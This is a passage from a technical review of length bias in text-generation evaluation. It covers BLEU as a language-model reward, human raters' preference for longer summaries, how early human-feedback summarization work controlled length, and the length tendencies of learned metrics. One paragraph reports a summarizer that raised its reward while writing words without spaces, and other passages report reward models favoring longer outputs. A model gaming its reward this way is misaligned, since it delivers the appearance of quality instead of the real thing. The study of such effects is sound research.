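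Statistical systems had similar side effects. Nakov's group had its system drop words it couldn't translate, which made the output slightly shorter. At test time the system also chose translations by their similarity to the other candidates, which made the output slightly longer. The group used the same settings for every version of PRO, so these choices can't explain the differences between versions. When systems use different search procedures, a difference in length is weak evidence about the metric that developers used for training.

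### BLEU as a reward for language models

Reinforcement learning on BLEU had a reputation for unstable training and poor output. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried it again with modern language models, to test whether BLEU could replace a reward model in training them to follow instructions. The references were existing answers to the same instructions, some written by people and some by other language models.

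First they tested how often BLEU agreed with users who had chosen between two chatbot responses. On about 900 pairs, always picking the longer response agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references reached 74.2%, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. BLEU was therefore measuring more than length, but neither its precision nor its brevity penalty achieved high agreement without the other.

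Agreement also varied with the length of the references. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were on average 1.6 times as long as the responses and gave over 72% agreement. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long and gave 69.5%. Across the models that supplied references, agreement tended to fall as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspected that the many unmatched n-grams drowned out the useful ones.

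The brevity penalty may be another reason. Making a response 10% longer multiplies its penalty factor by about 1.16 if the reference is 1.6 times as long as the response, and by about 1.5 if it is 4.5 times as long. With very long references, BLEU therefore comes closer to ranking responses by length alone.

Chang's group had a model write eight responses to each instruction, then trained it to make those with above-average BLEU more likely. They trained other copies of the model with the 8-billion-parameter reward model or by direct imitation of the references. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, BLEU training averaged 44.6 points over four benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, compared with 45.9 for the reward model and 40.0 for imitation. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good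 as the other in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%.

The BLEU-trained models didn't produce endless output, and they were less verbose and repetitive than the models trained by imitation. Both groups learned from the same references, so the length of the examples can't explain the difference. The difference is consistent with BLEU's formula, which lowers the score of responses that are too long or too short.

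It is harder to say how much of this was due to BLEU, because the researchers stopped every response at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, which would have limited length under any reward. The imitation runs instead had a limit of 1,024 tokens for the instruction and response together. A clearer test would be to train without a length limit, using BLEU both with and without the brevity penalty.

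Chang's group also smoothed BLEU to avoid zero scores and computed it separately for each response. This combination had made PRO's translations too short, but smoothing should matter less here because adding one to the n-gram counts barely changes the score of a response of several hundred words. The group got similar benchmark results when the reward was the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE, or when it was BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words.

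## Did human raters of summaries favor longer ones too?

People who rated news summaries usually gave longer ones higher scores, at least up to about 90 words. The preference disappeared when raters compared summaries with a reference and, in one study, when they judged each summary against its own length limit.

A judge trained on human ratings can learn whatever length preference those ratings contain. It should learn that preference if longer summaries are better for readers, but if raters overlook the extra reading time, the judge will learn the same mistake.

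### Length and informativeness

Sun and colleagues ran a pilot study with human raters alongside their work on ROUGE. They took 60 articles from Newsroom, a collection of news stories with summaries, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate six systems' summaries of them from 1 to 7. The informativeness question asked how well a summary captured the article's key points. Another asked how efficiently it conveyed the main point, with higher scores meant for less verbose summaries.

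| System | Average words | Informativeness | Efficiency | Informativeness relative to an extract of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments copied from the article | 31.3 | 2.96 | 3.59 | 0.75 |
| Pointer-Generator, version 1 | 41.5 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 0.73 |
| TextRank | 49.1 | 3.16 | 3.68 | 0.71 |
| Pointer-Generator, version 2 | 68.4 | 3.28 | 3.89 | 0.68 |
| Pointer-Generator, version 3 | 71.4 | 3.22 | 3.95 | 0.66 |
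| First three sentences | 78.8 | 3.36 | 3.72 | 0.67 |

Human ratings of informativeness correlated with summary length at 0.96. Efficiency ratings also tended to rise with length (0.73), although one might expect longer summaries to seem more verbose. With only six systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the efficiency result is not. The systems also differed in how they chose their content, so this comparison can't show that length caused the higher ratings.

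Sun's group therefore ran a second test using a single method. They copied whole sentences from the start of each article, up to one of four word limits, and had three workers rate each extract. The workers also saw the reference and could assume that it contained all the key points.

| Word limit | Actual average | Informativeness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
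| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness scores rose with each increase in extract length, by about 0.27 points per ten added words at first and 0.16 at the end. Efficiency scores showed no clear pattern, even though the longest extracts had more than twice as many words as the shortest.

The workers were right to rate the longer extracts as more informative, since each one contained everything in the shorter versions. Informativeness, like DUC's coverage, is a form of recall, so the higher ratings don't necessarily show a length bias. Sun and colleagues concluded that the field also needed human ratings of precision.

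They then divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating of an opening extract of the same length, much as they had divided ROUGE scores by those of random selection. This nearly reversed the order of the systems, as the last column of the first table shows. The first three sentences are themselves an opening extract, so they should score about 1, but they score 0.67. The two experiments evidently produced ratings on different scales, so only the order of the normalized scores is informative. The top score is also uncertain because the summaries that received it were shorter than any extract in the second experiment.

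### Opening sentences and news highlights

A larger project at OpenAI found a similar preference in ratings of overall quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained labelers rated CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries made of an article's first three sentences averaged 6.23, and the references, which are the news sites' own highlights, averaged 5.54. The three-sentence summaries were about 50% longer, at 475 characters compared with 314.

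The group used a regression to estimate how the extracts' ratings changed with length. It predicted a score of 5.68 for extracts as short as the references. By this estimate, length explains 0.55 points of the 0.69-point gap.

The estimate depends on which text is adjusted. The extracts gained 0.34 points per 100 characters, but the references gained only 0.14. At the references' rate, references of 475 characters would score about 5.77, and length would explain a third of the gap. Both calculations compare long summaries of some articles with short summaries of others, so differences between the articles may affect the results.

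Raters scored longer summaries higher within each of the ten sources that the group tested, by 0.14 to 1.28 points per 100 characters. But length was not the only reason the references did badly. T5, a neural system whose summaries averaged 316 characters, scored 5.92, well above references of almost the same length.

To find other reasons, Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of the comparisons between references and opening sentences. In 20, the labelers had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for people who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article, which labelers had to treat as made up. Excluding the 20 cases would improve the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, but this somewhat overstates the effect of these faults because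 it leaves in the 7 cases where the references scored higher by a similar margin.

These explanations overlap, since a reference summary that omits a key point is often shorter as a result. The labelers were right to mark down such omissions, whatever the summary's length.

The instructions gave labelers little reason to mark down long summaries. Labelers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, which meant how well the summary represented the original. None of the four scales measured conciseness. The group's separate instructions for choosing between two summaries listed conciseness fifth among six criteria, roughly in order of importance. A reward model that the group trained on such choices favored longer summaries more than people did.

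### Rating summaries without the article

Raters may prefer longer summaries because they compare summaries with the article and find that longer ones cover more of it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* tested this by also collecting ratings from people who had not seen the article. Its benchmark, RoSE, includes several kinds of human judgment of the same summaries, written by 12 systems for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

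Some raters saw only the summaries and had to imagine that each described a longer news story. Others read the article and rated how well the summary captured all the important points and nothing else. A third set of ratings measured how similar the summary's information was to the reference. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 under each condition.

| What raters compared the summary with | Correlation with length, between systems | Correlation with length, between summaries of one article |
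|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| The article | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| The reference | −0.550 | −0.107 |

Raters who had not seen the article could not check whether a summary covered its important facts, so they must have preferred longer summaries for another reason, perhaps the reasonable guess that longer summaries contain more. But their ratings of the systems correlated at 0.926 with those of raters who had the article, which suggests that the second group also relied heavily on general impressions.

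A small follow-up with four raters supports this. The scores a rater gave a summary with and without the article correlated at 0.404, while different raters' scores with the article correlated at only 0.188. Each rater had judged only about 20 examples. Agreement between raters was also low in the main study, at 0.22 for ratings with the article, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

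When raters compared summaries with the reference, they preferred shorter ones instead. The references averaged 55 words and all 12 systems wrote longer summaries, so the longest ones probably contained more material that the reference lacked.

The question raters are asked also changes which metrics look reliable. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 F1 and human ratings of the systems was 0.840 when raters judged summaries against the reference and −0.212 when they judged them against the article.

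Length does not explain all the differences between systems. In another comparison, GPT-3, an early large language model, and BART, a smaller model trained on news summaries, both wrote summaries averaging 69.5 words. Raters who were shown the article gave GPT-3 3.76 and BART 3.52, while the reference summaries scored lowest, at 2.94.

GPT-3's summaries also contained the fewest facts from the references. For one article about a football match, GPT-3 included 3 of the reference's 9 facts and BRIO, another model trained on news summaries, included 7. Raters who could see the article still preferred GPT-3's summary, by 4.00 to 3.33. It reported what television pundits thought of a collision between two players, which the reference omitted but a reader might want to know.

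### A penalty for summaries longer than the reference

RoSE's main score counts facts instead of asking for a general rating. The researchers split each reference into short factual statements, and raters marked which ones the summary contained. Agreement was much higher, at about 0.76. The share of facts found is another form of recall, so the researchers also calculated a version that penalizes length:

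normalized score = (facts found / facts in the reference) × exp(min(0, (1 − c/r) / α))

As before, *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. The exponential factor is 1 for summaries no longer than the reference and falls as they get longer, so it resembles BLEU's brevity penalty in reverse. A smaller α makes it harsher. The researchers chose 2 for CNN/Daily Mail, 5 for XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, and 0.5 for SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries. The resulting factors, calculated from the formula, are:

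| Summary length / reference length | XSum (α = 5) | CNN/Daily Mail (α = 2) | SamSum (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110% | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.819 |
| 140% | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.449 |
| 200% | 0.819 | 0.607 | 0.135 |

With a 55-word reference and α = 2, extending a summary ten words past the reference length improves its score only if the number of facts found rises by about 10%.

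The penalty greatly reduced the gap between GSum and GLOBAL, the two systems with similar ROUGE scores and a 40% difference in length. GSum's summaries contained 44.5% of the facts and GLOBAL's contained 36.4%, but their normalized scores were 34.9 and 34.1. GLOBAL rose from last place among the 12 systems to fifth.

The normalized score can't show whether raters are biased toward length, because the researchers chose α to remove the correlation between score and length. Among summaries of the same article, that correlation fell to −0.007. If the longer summaries were better, the penalty would remove that advantage too. The three values of α differ by a factor of ten, which reflects the systems and datasets more than any measured effort of reading.

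### Is the extra coverage worth the reading time?

Raters may prefer longer summaries because they value coverage, and with good reason, since a summary that omits an important fact can leave the reader misinformed or force them to open the article. Or they may not count the extra reading against longer summaries. A rater who has just read a 700-word article as part of a paid task will barely notice another 30 words, but someone scanning dozens of summaries will.

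Extra words can also make the same information easier to read. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked people which of three summaries they would want to see while browsing the web. A majority of raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of CNN articles and 57% of BBC articles. The researchers had the impression that GPT-3's summaries contained about as much information as the other two but were wordier and easier to understand.

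They also measured the correlation between GPT-3's votes and how much longer its summary was than its closest rival's. It was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for BBC, so length differences can't explain most of the votes. But if raters favored the longer-looking summary by the same amount however large the gap, this test could miss it. When raters of the CNN summaries chose T0, the third system, as the worst, they often gave its short length as a reason.

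Raters do not always prefer longer summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The references were shorter relative to their sources, yet raters ranked them above each model in 66% to 90% of cases and found them more informative. These references may have been better than the CNN/Daily Mail highlights. The result shows that good content selection can outweigh length, but raters could still have had a smaller preference for length.

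To test for length bias directly, researchers could add words with no new content to a summary and have different people rate each version. If the padded version scored higher without being easier to read, the ratings would contain a length bias. Raters would be responding to coverage if only new facts raised the score. Researchers could also use RoSE's data for a rougher check of whether length still predicts the rating among summaries with the same number of facts, although RoSE counts only facts that appear in the reference.

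Even a rating that depends only on coverage doesn't show that an extra fact is worth the time it takes to read. Researchers could measure that by giving people a task, such as answering questions about the news, and recording their accuracy and reading time. The best length would probably vary with the task, since earlier research cited by Sun and colleagues found that people prefer different lengths for different kinds of information.

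Clearer instructions may also reduce raters' preference for longer summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labelers to judge each summary by how well it used its length. Given a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, for example, they had to decide which did so better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. This suggests that people can largely set length aside when asked to, but having them rate the same summaries with and without the instruction would be a stronger test.

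## How did early human-feedback training for summarization control length?

Researchers at OpenAI, who ran the best-known early experiments, controlled length mainly by limiting it in advance. Their models had to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and people compared the results with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The trained models still wrote longer summaries than the references, so the researchers also estimated how often people would have preferred the models' summaries at equal length. This adjustment lowered the best model's preference rate over the references from about 70% to about 65%.

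This estimate can't separate useful extra content from padding. The reward model used in training also favored longer summaries somewhat more than people did. In a later project on summarizing books, many of the same researchers instead told labelers to account for length when judging summaries.

### From comparisons to a trained summarizer

Human-feedback training replaces ROUGE with a score learned from people's choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles. They did this partly because Paulus's group had found that training on ROUGE alone can make summaries worse.

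A model first writes two or more summaries of the same text, and a person picks the best. Ziegler's labellers chose among four, so they could compare more summaries each time they read a text. Stiennon and colleagues later had labellers compare two at a time.

The researchers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score *r*, and for a pair of summaries the difference in scores determines the predicted preference:

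probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is 0.73.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer so that its summaries score higher. If it pursued the score alone, it could end up writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

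reward = r − β × log(P_new / P_start)

P_new is the probability the summarizer currently assigns to the summary, and P_start is the probability the starting model assigns to it. Stiennon's group set β to 0.05 in its main runs. At that setting, a summary that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.23 points.

This penalty does not always prevent a model from earning high reward for bad summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Reddit experiments with openly available models. In two runs, the smallest summarizer drifted unusually far. Its reward was higher than in the other runs, but it wrote sentences with no spaces between the words, and an LLM judge preferred its summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

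The reward has no separate term for length, so if the reward model has learned to score longer summaries higher, reinforcement learning will make the output longer. To prevent this, developers have to limit the length of the output or change what the labelers reward.

### A range of 55 to 75 tokens

Ziegler's group did the former. Its models could write up to 75 tokens, and labelers saw only summaries with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, cut off at that line break. During reinforcement learning, the group gave any summary without such a line break a fixed score of −1. It had scaled the scores so that the starting model's outputs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so these summaries scored one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

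The rule's main purpose seems to have been to show labelers text with a natural ending. It also kept the summaries close in length, since the longest could be at most 36% longer than the shortest.

The labelers' written instructions asked for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, but did not mention length. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers because the model mostly copied whole sentences. They suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to verify accuracy.

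Length may have contributed too, because the 55-token minimum applied to generated summaries but not to the references. In one example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the reference has 27 words and the model's summary has 50. Length is less likely to explain why labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary (55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news), because the researchers had cut both in the same way.

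### Limits on the Reddit summaries

Stiennon's group wanted to close the gap between what labelers rewarded and what the researchers considered a good summary. It trained its labelers more closely and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. It also used larger models (1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters) and planned for length from the start.

The data came from about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added short summaries. The group kept only posts with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which, together with other filters, left 123,169. Summaries under 16 tokens had usually been poor. The group also expected its models to write close to the maximum length, and needed enough references of similar length for a fair comparison.

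The reward model was later found to score the summaries the group had removed at least 0.5 points lower on average, which corresponds to odds of being preferred about 1.6 times worse. This is weak evidence that the short ones were worse, because the reward model tended to score longer summaries higher.

The task was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues found that summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within this limit. They suspect that the training gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had not ended by then, as Ziegler's group had done. The average reference summary scored 0, so an unfinished summary would have scored below the average reference however good its content.

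Some of the summaries that labelers compared exceeded the limit. Huang and colleagues found summaries of up to 169 tokens in the released comparisons, though they counted tokens slightly differently, so the 48-token limit corresponds to 53 in their count. The median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30, so any overall tendency to choose the longer summary was modest.

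Labelers had little reason to prefer a shorter summary within the limit. The researchers defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read the post, and conciseness was low on their list of criteria. A model could therefore do better with labelers by using most of the space to cover more of the post, much as a system could raise its ROUGE recall by filling DUC's 665 bytes. The trained models wrote toward the upper end of the range, and the researchers attributed this to the labelers' preferences under the limit.

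### Estimating preferences at equal length

Before any correction for length, labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the larger one's about 70% of the time. A supervised model ten times the size of the smaller one, trained only to imitate the references, reached 43%. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, so length could account for part of their lead.

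To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts which summary a labeler will prefer from two things, which systems wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In its usual form, the model is:

log odds that people prefer A to B = q_A − q_B + γ × log(length of A / length of B)

Each system has its own coefficient *q*, and γ measures how strongly preference depends on relative length. Setting the length ratio to 1 makes its logarithm 0, which leaves only the difference between the systems. This gives a length-controlled preference, which estimates how often people would prefer one system's summaries to another's if both were equally long.

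The following example uses invented coefficients, chosen to give results close to the published ones. The references have 32 tokens and a coefficient of 0, and γ is 1.

| System | Tokens | q | Log length ratio | Preferred to references at actual length | Preferred at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback model | 40 | 0.62 | 0.223 | 70% | 65% |
| Supervised model | 28 | −0.07 | −0.134 | 45% | 48% |

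For the feedback model, the log odds at actual length are 0.62 + 0.223 = 0.843, or a probability of 70%. Without the length term, they are 0.62, or 65%. With γ = 1, a 25% longer summary has 25% higher odds of winning, and the correction removes that advantage.

The feedback model leads the supervised model by 25 points at actual length and by 17 at equal length, so length accounts for about a third of the gap. Correcting for length narrows the gap by more than 5 points because it also raises the score of the supervised model, whose summaries in the example are shorter than the references.

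In the published results, correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the feedback models' summaries to the references by about 5 percentage points. They still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size.

The group also plotted preferences separately for summaries of different lengths. The feedback model did better than both the supervised model and the references at every length plotted. This is good evidence that it had learned to do more than write longer summaries, because the comparison doesn't depend on a single estimate of γ.

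### What the regression assumes

The size of the correction depends on γ. If the feedback model in the invented example still won 70% of comparisons at actual length, it would win about 60% at equal length with a γ of 2, and 67.5% with a γ of 0.5. An error in γ can therefore change the estimate by more than the 5-point correction.

The regression can estimate γ only because each system's summaries vary in length. If the feedback model's summaries were always 25% longer than the references, no calculation could separate a preference for the system from a preference for length. Without enough overlap in length, the equal-length estimate would depend on extrapolation. The 24-token minimum helped by removing very short references.

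Using a single γ also assumes that a given relative increase in length has the same effect for every system, which is doubtful because an extra sentence from a good summarizer is more likely to tell the reader something important. In the group's separate ratings of news summaries, the gain from 100 extra characters varied about ninefold between sources. The formula also assumes that the effect never reverses, though beyond some length readers would presumably prefer a shorter summary. Both assumptions are safer for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens than for outputs of unrestricted length.

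Setting the length ratio to 1 also doesn't show how labelers would have judged shorter summaries from the model, since they never saw versions written to match the length of each reference. With less space, the model might drop only its least important detail, or it might have to leave out the point of the story.

The correction's most important problem is that it also removes the benefit of the extra coverage that length allows. When labelers rated the summaries on separate scales, the feedback models did better than the supervised ones on every scale, especially coverage. Suppose a post describes a quarrel and asks whether to apologize, and only the longer of two summaries includes the question. A labeler has good reason to prefer the longer summary, but the regression attributes part of this preference to length.

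The 5-point difference therefore measures a length effect, but the regression can't show how much of it was length bias. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that either a shorter or a longer summary might be better, depending on how the reader weighs conciseness against coverage. The 70% figure suits a reader who is happy with any length under 48 tokens, while the 65% figure is more useful for judging whether the model wrote better summaries at the same length.

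### Did the reward model favor length more than people did?

The group could test its reward models more directly than its summarizers. It had labelers improve existing summaries with minimal edits, then had other labelers compare each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. The reward models scored the same pairs. The table gives the share of edits that each preferred to the original:

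| | Edits that shortened the summary | Edits that lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |

According to the paper's appendix, the larger reward model favored edits that lengthened a summary about as often as people did, but favored edits that shortened one 10 percentage points less often. The main text reports a gap of 14 points for the shortening edits, with 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

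Across all edits, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 83.7% of the time, and people preferred it 85.6% of the time. The reward model's errors on edits that shortened the summary are hard to see in these overall rates. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits were of this kind, so the errors had little effect on the model's overall rate.

The test comes close to holding quality constant, because each pair differs only by a small edit that a person intended as an improvement. But edits that shorten a summary may correct different faults from those that lengthen it, such as by deleting a false claim rather than adding a missing fact. If the reward model was worse at detecting false claims, it would score some deletions too low for a reason other than length.

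A cruder test used artificial summaries, comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, which adds words but no information. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4% of the time.

The group also added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts that told embarrassing stories and didn't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 25% of the time. Length is not the only possible explanation, because about two thirds of the dataset's posts were about relationships, where requests for advice are common. The two tests also gave opposite results on whether a larger reward model is more likely to favor padded summaries.

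The last test used pairs of summaries that the same model had written for the same post, so differences between systems could not affect the result. The table shows how often labelers, the larger reward model and ROUGE agreed with a rule that always picks the longer summary:

| Source of both summaries | Labelers | Reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 54.4% | 54.3% | 58.6% |
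| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 56.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model | 55.8% | 59.8% | 50.3% |

The reward model matched the labelers' modest preference for longer summaries on the first set and exceeded it by 3 to 4 points on the other two. The difference is more than twice its standard error for the larger supervised model but within the margin of error for the feedback model. The researchers chose the longer summary about as often (55.5%) when they judged the first set themselves, so the labelers' preference was not a sign that they had misunderstood the task.

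On the second set, ROUGE and the reward model favored longer summaries equally often, but the reward model was much more accurate. It agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other. ROUGE agreed with labelers 56.9% of the time, no better than always picking the longer summary.

These tests don't reveal how much of the feedback model's extra length came from the reward model's errors, since labelers preferred longer summaries too.

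### Training without a tight limit

When models have room to write longer outputs, length can account for much more of the gain in reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three other tasks with reward models based on preference data. They used a different method to separate length from other improvements, sorting outputs into 20-token length bands and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of outputs.

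| Task | Average tokens before and after training | Total gain in reward | Share of the gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

For general questions, almost all of the gain came from answers moving into longer length bands. Technical answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before training.

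Comparing outputs within length bands avoids estimating a coefficient like γ, but it still requires overlap in length. After training, few answers to general questions were as short as before. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with three times the drift penalty, which kept these answers at 120 tokens on average. The share of the gain within bands rose to only 15.1%, so lack of overlap was not the main reason for the low figure.

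These percentages are shares of the reward model's score, so they are not comparable with the one third that Stiennon's group found, which is a share of human preferences. Singhal and colleagues traced the growth in length mainly to the reward models. They wrote that earlier researchers, including Stiennon's group, had noticed the growth but largely dismissed it as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm. That is not quite fair to Stiennon's group, which measured length's effect on preferences and reported its reward model's bias.

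Some researchers deliberately trained a reward model to prefer longer summaries. In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) found that summarizers often produced text that was off topic or too short before they learned to write good summaries. They also cited earlier work in which people found longer summaries clearer and more informative. They therefore generated a long and a short summary of each document and trained the reward model to rank the long one higher.

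Other training pairs taught the reward model to recognize the topic and to prefer a human summary to a machine summary of similar length. The second kind of pair held length roughly constant, so the reward model could learn about quality from it. The rule that longer is better may help a system whose summaries are too short, but it would keep rewarding extra length once the summaries were long enough. Nguyen and colleagues simulated their users by choosing the summary with the higher ROUGE score, so their results don't show whether people would have liked the longer summaries.

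### Judging each summary against its own budget

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* divides a book into passages, summarizes each one, and then summarizes the summaries until only one is left. The researchers addressed length when people judged the summaries, to avoid repeating the problem with the Reddit posts, where a preference for longer summaries led models to use most of the space available.

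They therefore told labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. As an invented example, suppose a 100-token summary contains five important events where the best possible summary of that length would contain six, and a 200-token summary contains eight where the best would contain twelve. The longer summary covers more of the book, but the shorter one uses its budget better, so labelers should choose it.

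This rule removes the automatic advantage of length without a correction formula, and a longer summary can still win if its extra content is good enough. The rule also makes labeling harder, because the labeler has to imagine what a good summary of each length would contain. Two labelers can disagree about that even if they agree on all the facts.

Such judgments teach a reward model little about which length is best. If a 100-token summary and a 200-token one are both good for their length, the labeler has no reason to prefer either, even if most readers would want the shorter one. Something else then has to determine how long the model's summaries are.

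In this project, the human-written examples helped control length. The researchers gave the writers a range of target lengths, mostly between 100 and 200 tokens, so that the model would learn to write summaries of different lengths. They also set upper limits of 128 tokens for summaries of the book's own text, 192 for the next level and 384 for levels above that. They cut off anything longer before labelers saw it, but the models did not often reach the limits.

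The coverage instructions also discouraged padding by requiring labelers to mark a summary down for including minor details as well as for omitting important ones. Coverage scores therefore partly measured precision.

Since length had no significant effect on the ratings, the researchers did not need to control for it afterward. The result supports the combined approach, but it can't show how much the budget instruction contributed, because the project also differed from the Reddit experiments in its texts, coverage rule, example summaries and length limits.

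## Which way do learned metrics lean on length?

Some learned metrics favor longer text, others favor shorter text, and the same metric can change direction with the task. For summaries, scores on most metrics rose with length, but BERTScore fell with length when the summaries described the wrong article. Translation metrics trained on human ratings slightly favored the shorter of two equally good translations, while an LLM judge based on Google's Gemini favored the longer one.

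BLEU's formula shows how ten extra words will change a score. Learned metrics have no brevity penalty or length limit, and nobody can work out the effect of length from a neural network's billions of parameters, so researchers have to measure it.

### From matching words to predicting ratings

BLEU and ROUGE usually give no credit for a synonym. BERTScore does, because it compares words by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each word's meaning in context. It pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text. Precision is the average similarity over the output's words, recall is the average over the reference's words, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

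COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains MetricX. The network first learns from ratings between 0 and 100, mostly by non-experts. It then learns from a mixture of these ratings and scores from a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark the errors in a translation. Each minor error generally adds 1 point and each major error adds 5, so a translation with no errors scores 0. The developers also add artificial examples of faults that are rare in the rating data, including translations that say too much or too little.

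A prompted LLM judge needs no training on ratings. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, for example, GPT-4 lists a translation's errors and their severity, and a program adds up the penalties.

These metrics usually rank translation systems better than word counting does. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, list how often metrics put two systems in the same order as human raters did: 62.7% of the time for BLEU, 70.6% for BERTScore, 80.6% for a 2022 version of COMET and 86.6% for MetricX-24. GPT-4o reached 86.5% with one of their prompts. But Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, note that chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, did about as well as LLM-based metrics in a 2025 evaluation.

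### Fourteen metrics for summaries

The Guo and Vosoughi experiment that showed a length bias in ROUGE-1 covered 14 metrics. They used three neural systems' summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, WikiHow how-to guides and Reddit posts. The table shows how much some of the scores changed, on a 100-point scale, for each ten-percentile increase in summary length. The first number in each cell is for summaries scored against the right article, and the second is for shuffled summaries scored against the wrong one.

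| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 1.43 / 0.86 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| chrF | 1.33 / 0.95 | 1.23 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| MoverScore | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| BLANC | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 / −0.42 | 0.26 / −1.05 | −1.10 / −1.12 |

The sizes of the length effects are hard to compare between metrics because some metrics use only a small part of the scale. The signs and the change within each cell are more informative. MoverScore, which also uses embeddings, rose much less with length after shuffling. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model guess missing words in the article. Its score rose clearly with length when the summary was paired with the right article and hardly at all when it was paired with the wrong one,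 as it should if longer summaries help only when they contain relevant information.

On all three datasets, longer summaries of the wrong article got lower BERTScores. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that BERTScore depends on a text's meaning, which may become diluted as the text gets longer. On CNN/Daily Mail and WikiHow, longer summaries of the right article scored slightly higher, apparently because relevant content outweighed this effect. On Reddit, BERTScore fell with length by about the same amount whether the summaries were about the right article or the wrong one.

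### Adjusting scores to the reference length

Guo and Vosoughi also tried to remove the length effect. Scores did not rise in a straight line with length, so they used a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely each score is for a given combination of other variables. They sorted articles, references and summaries into ten length bands each. The network learned which scores went with which bands, taking into account which system wrote the summary.

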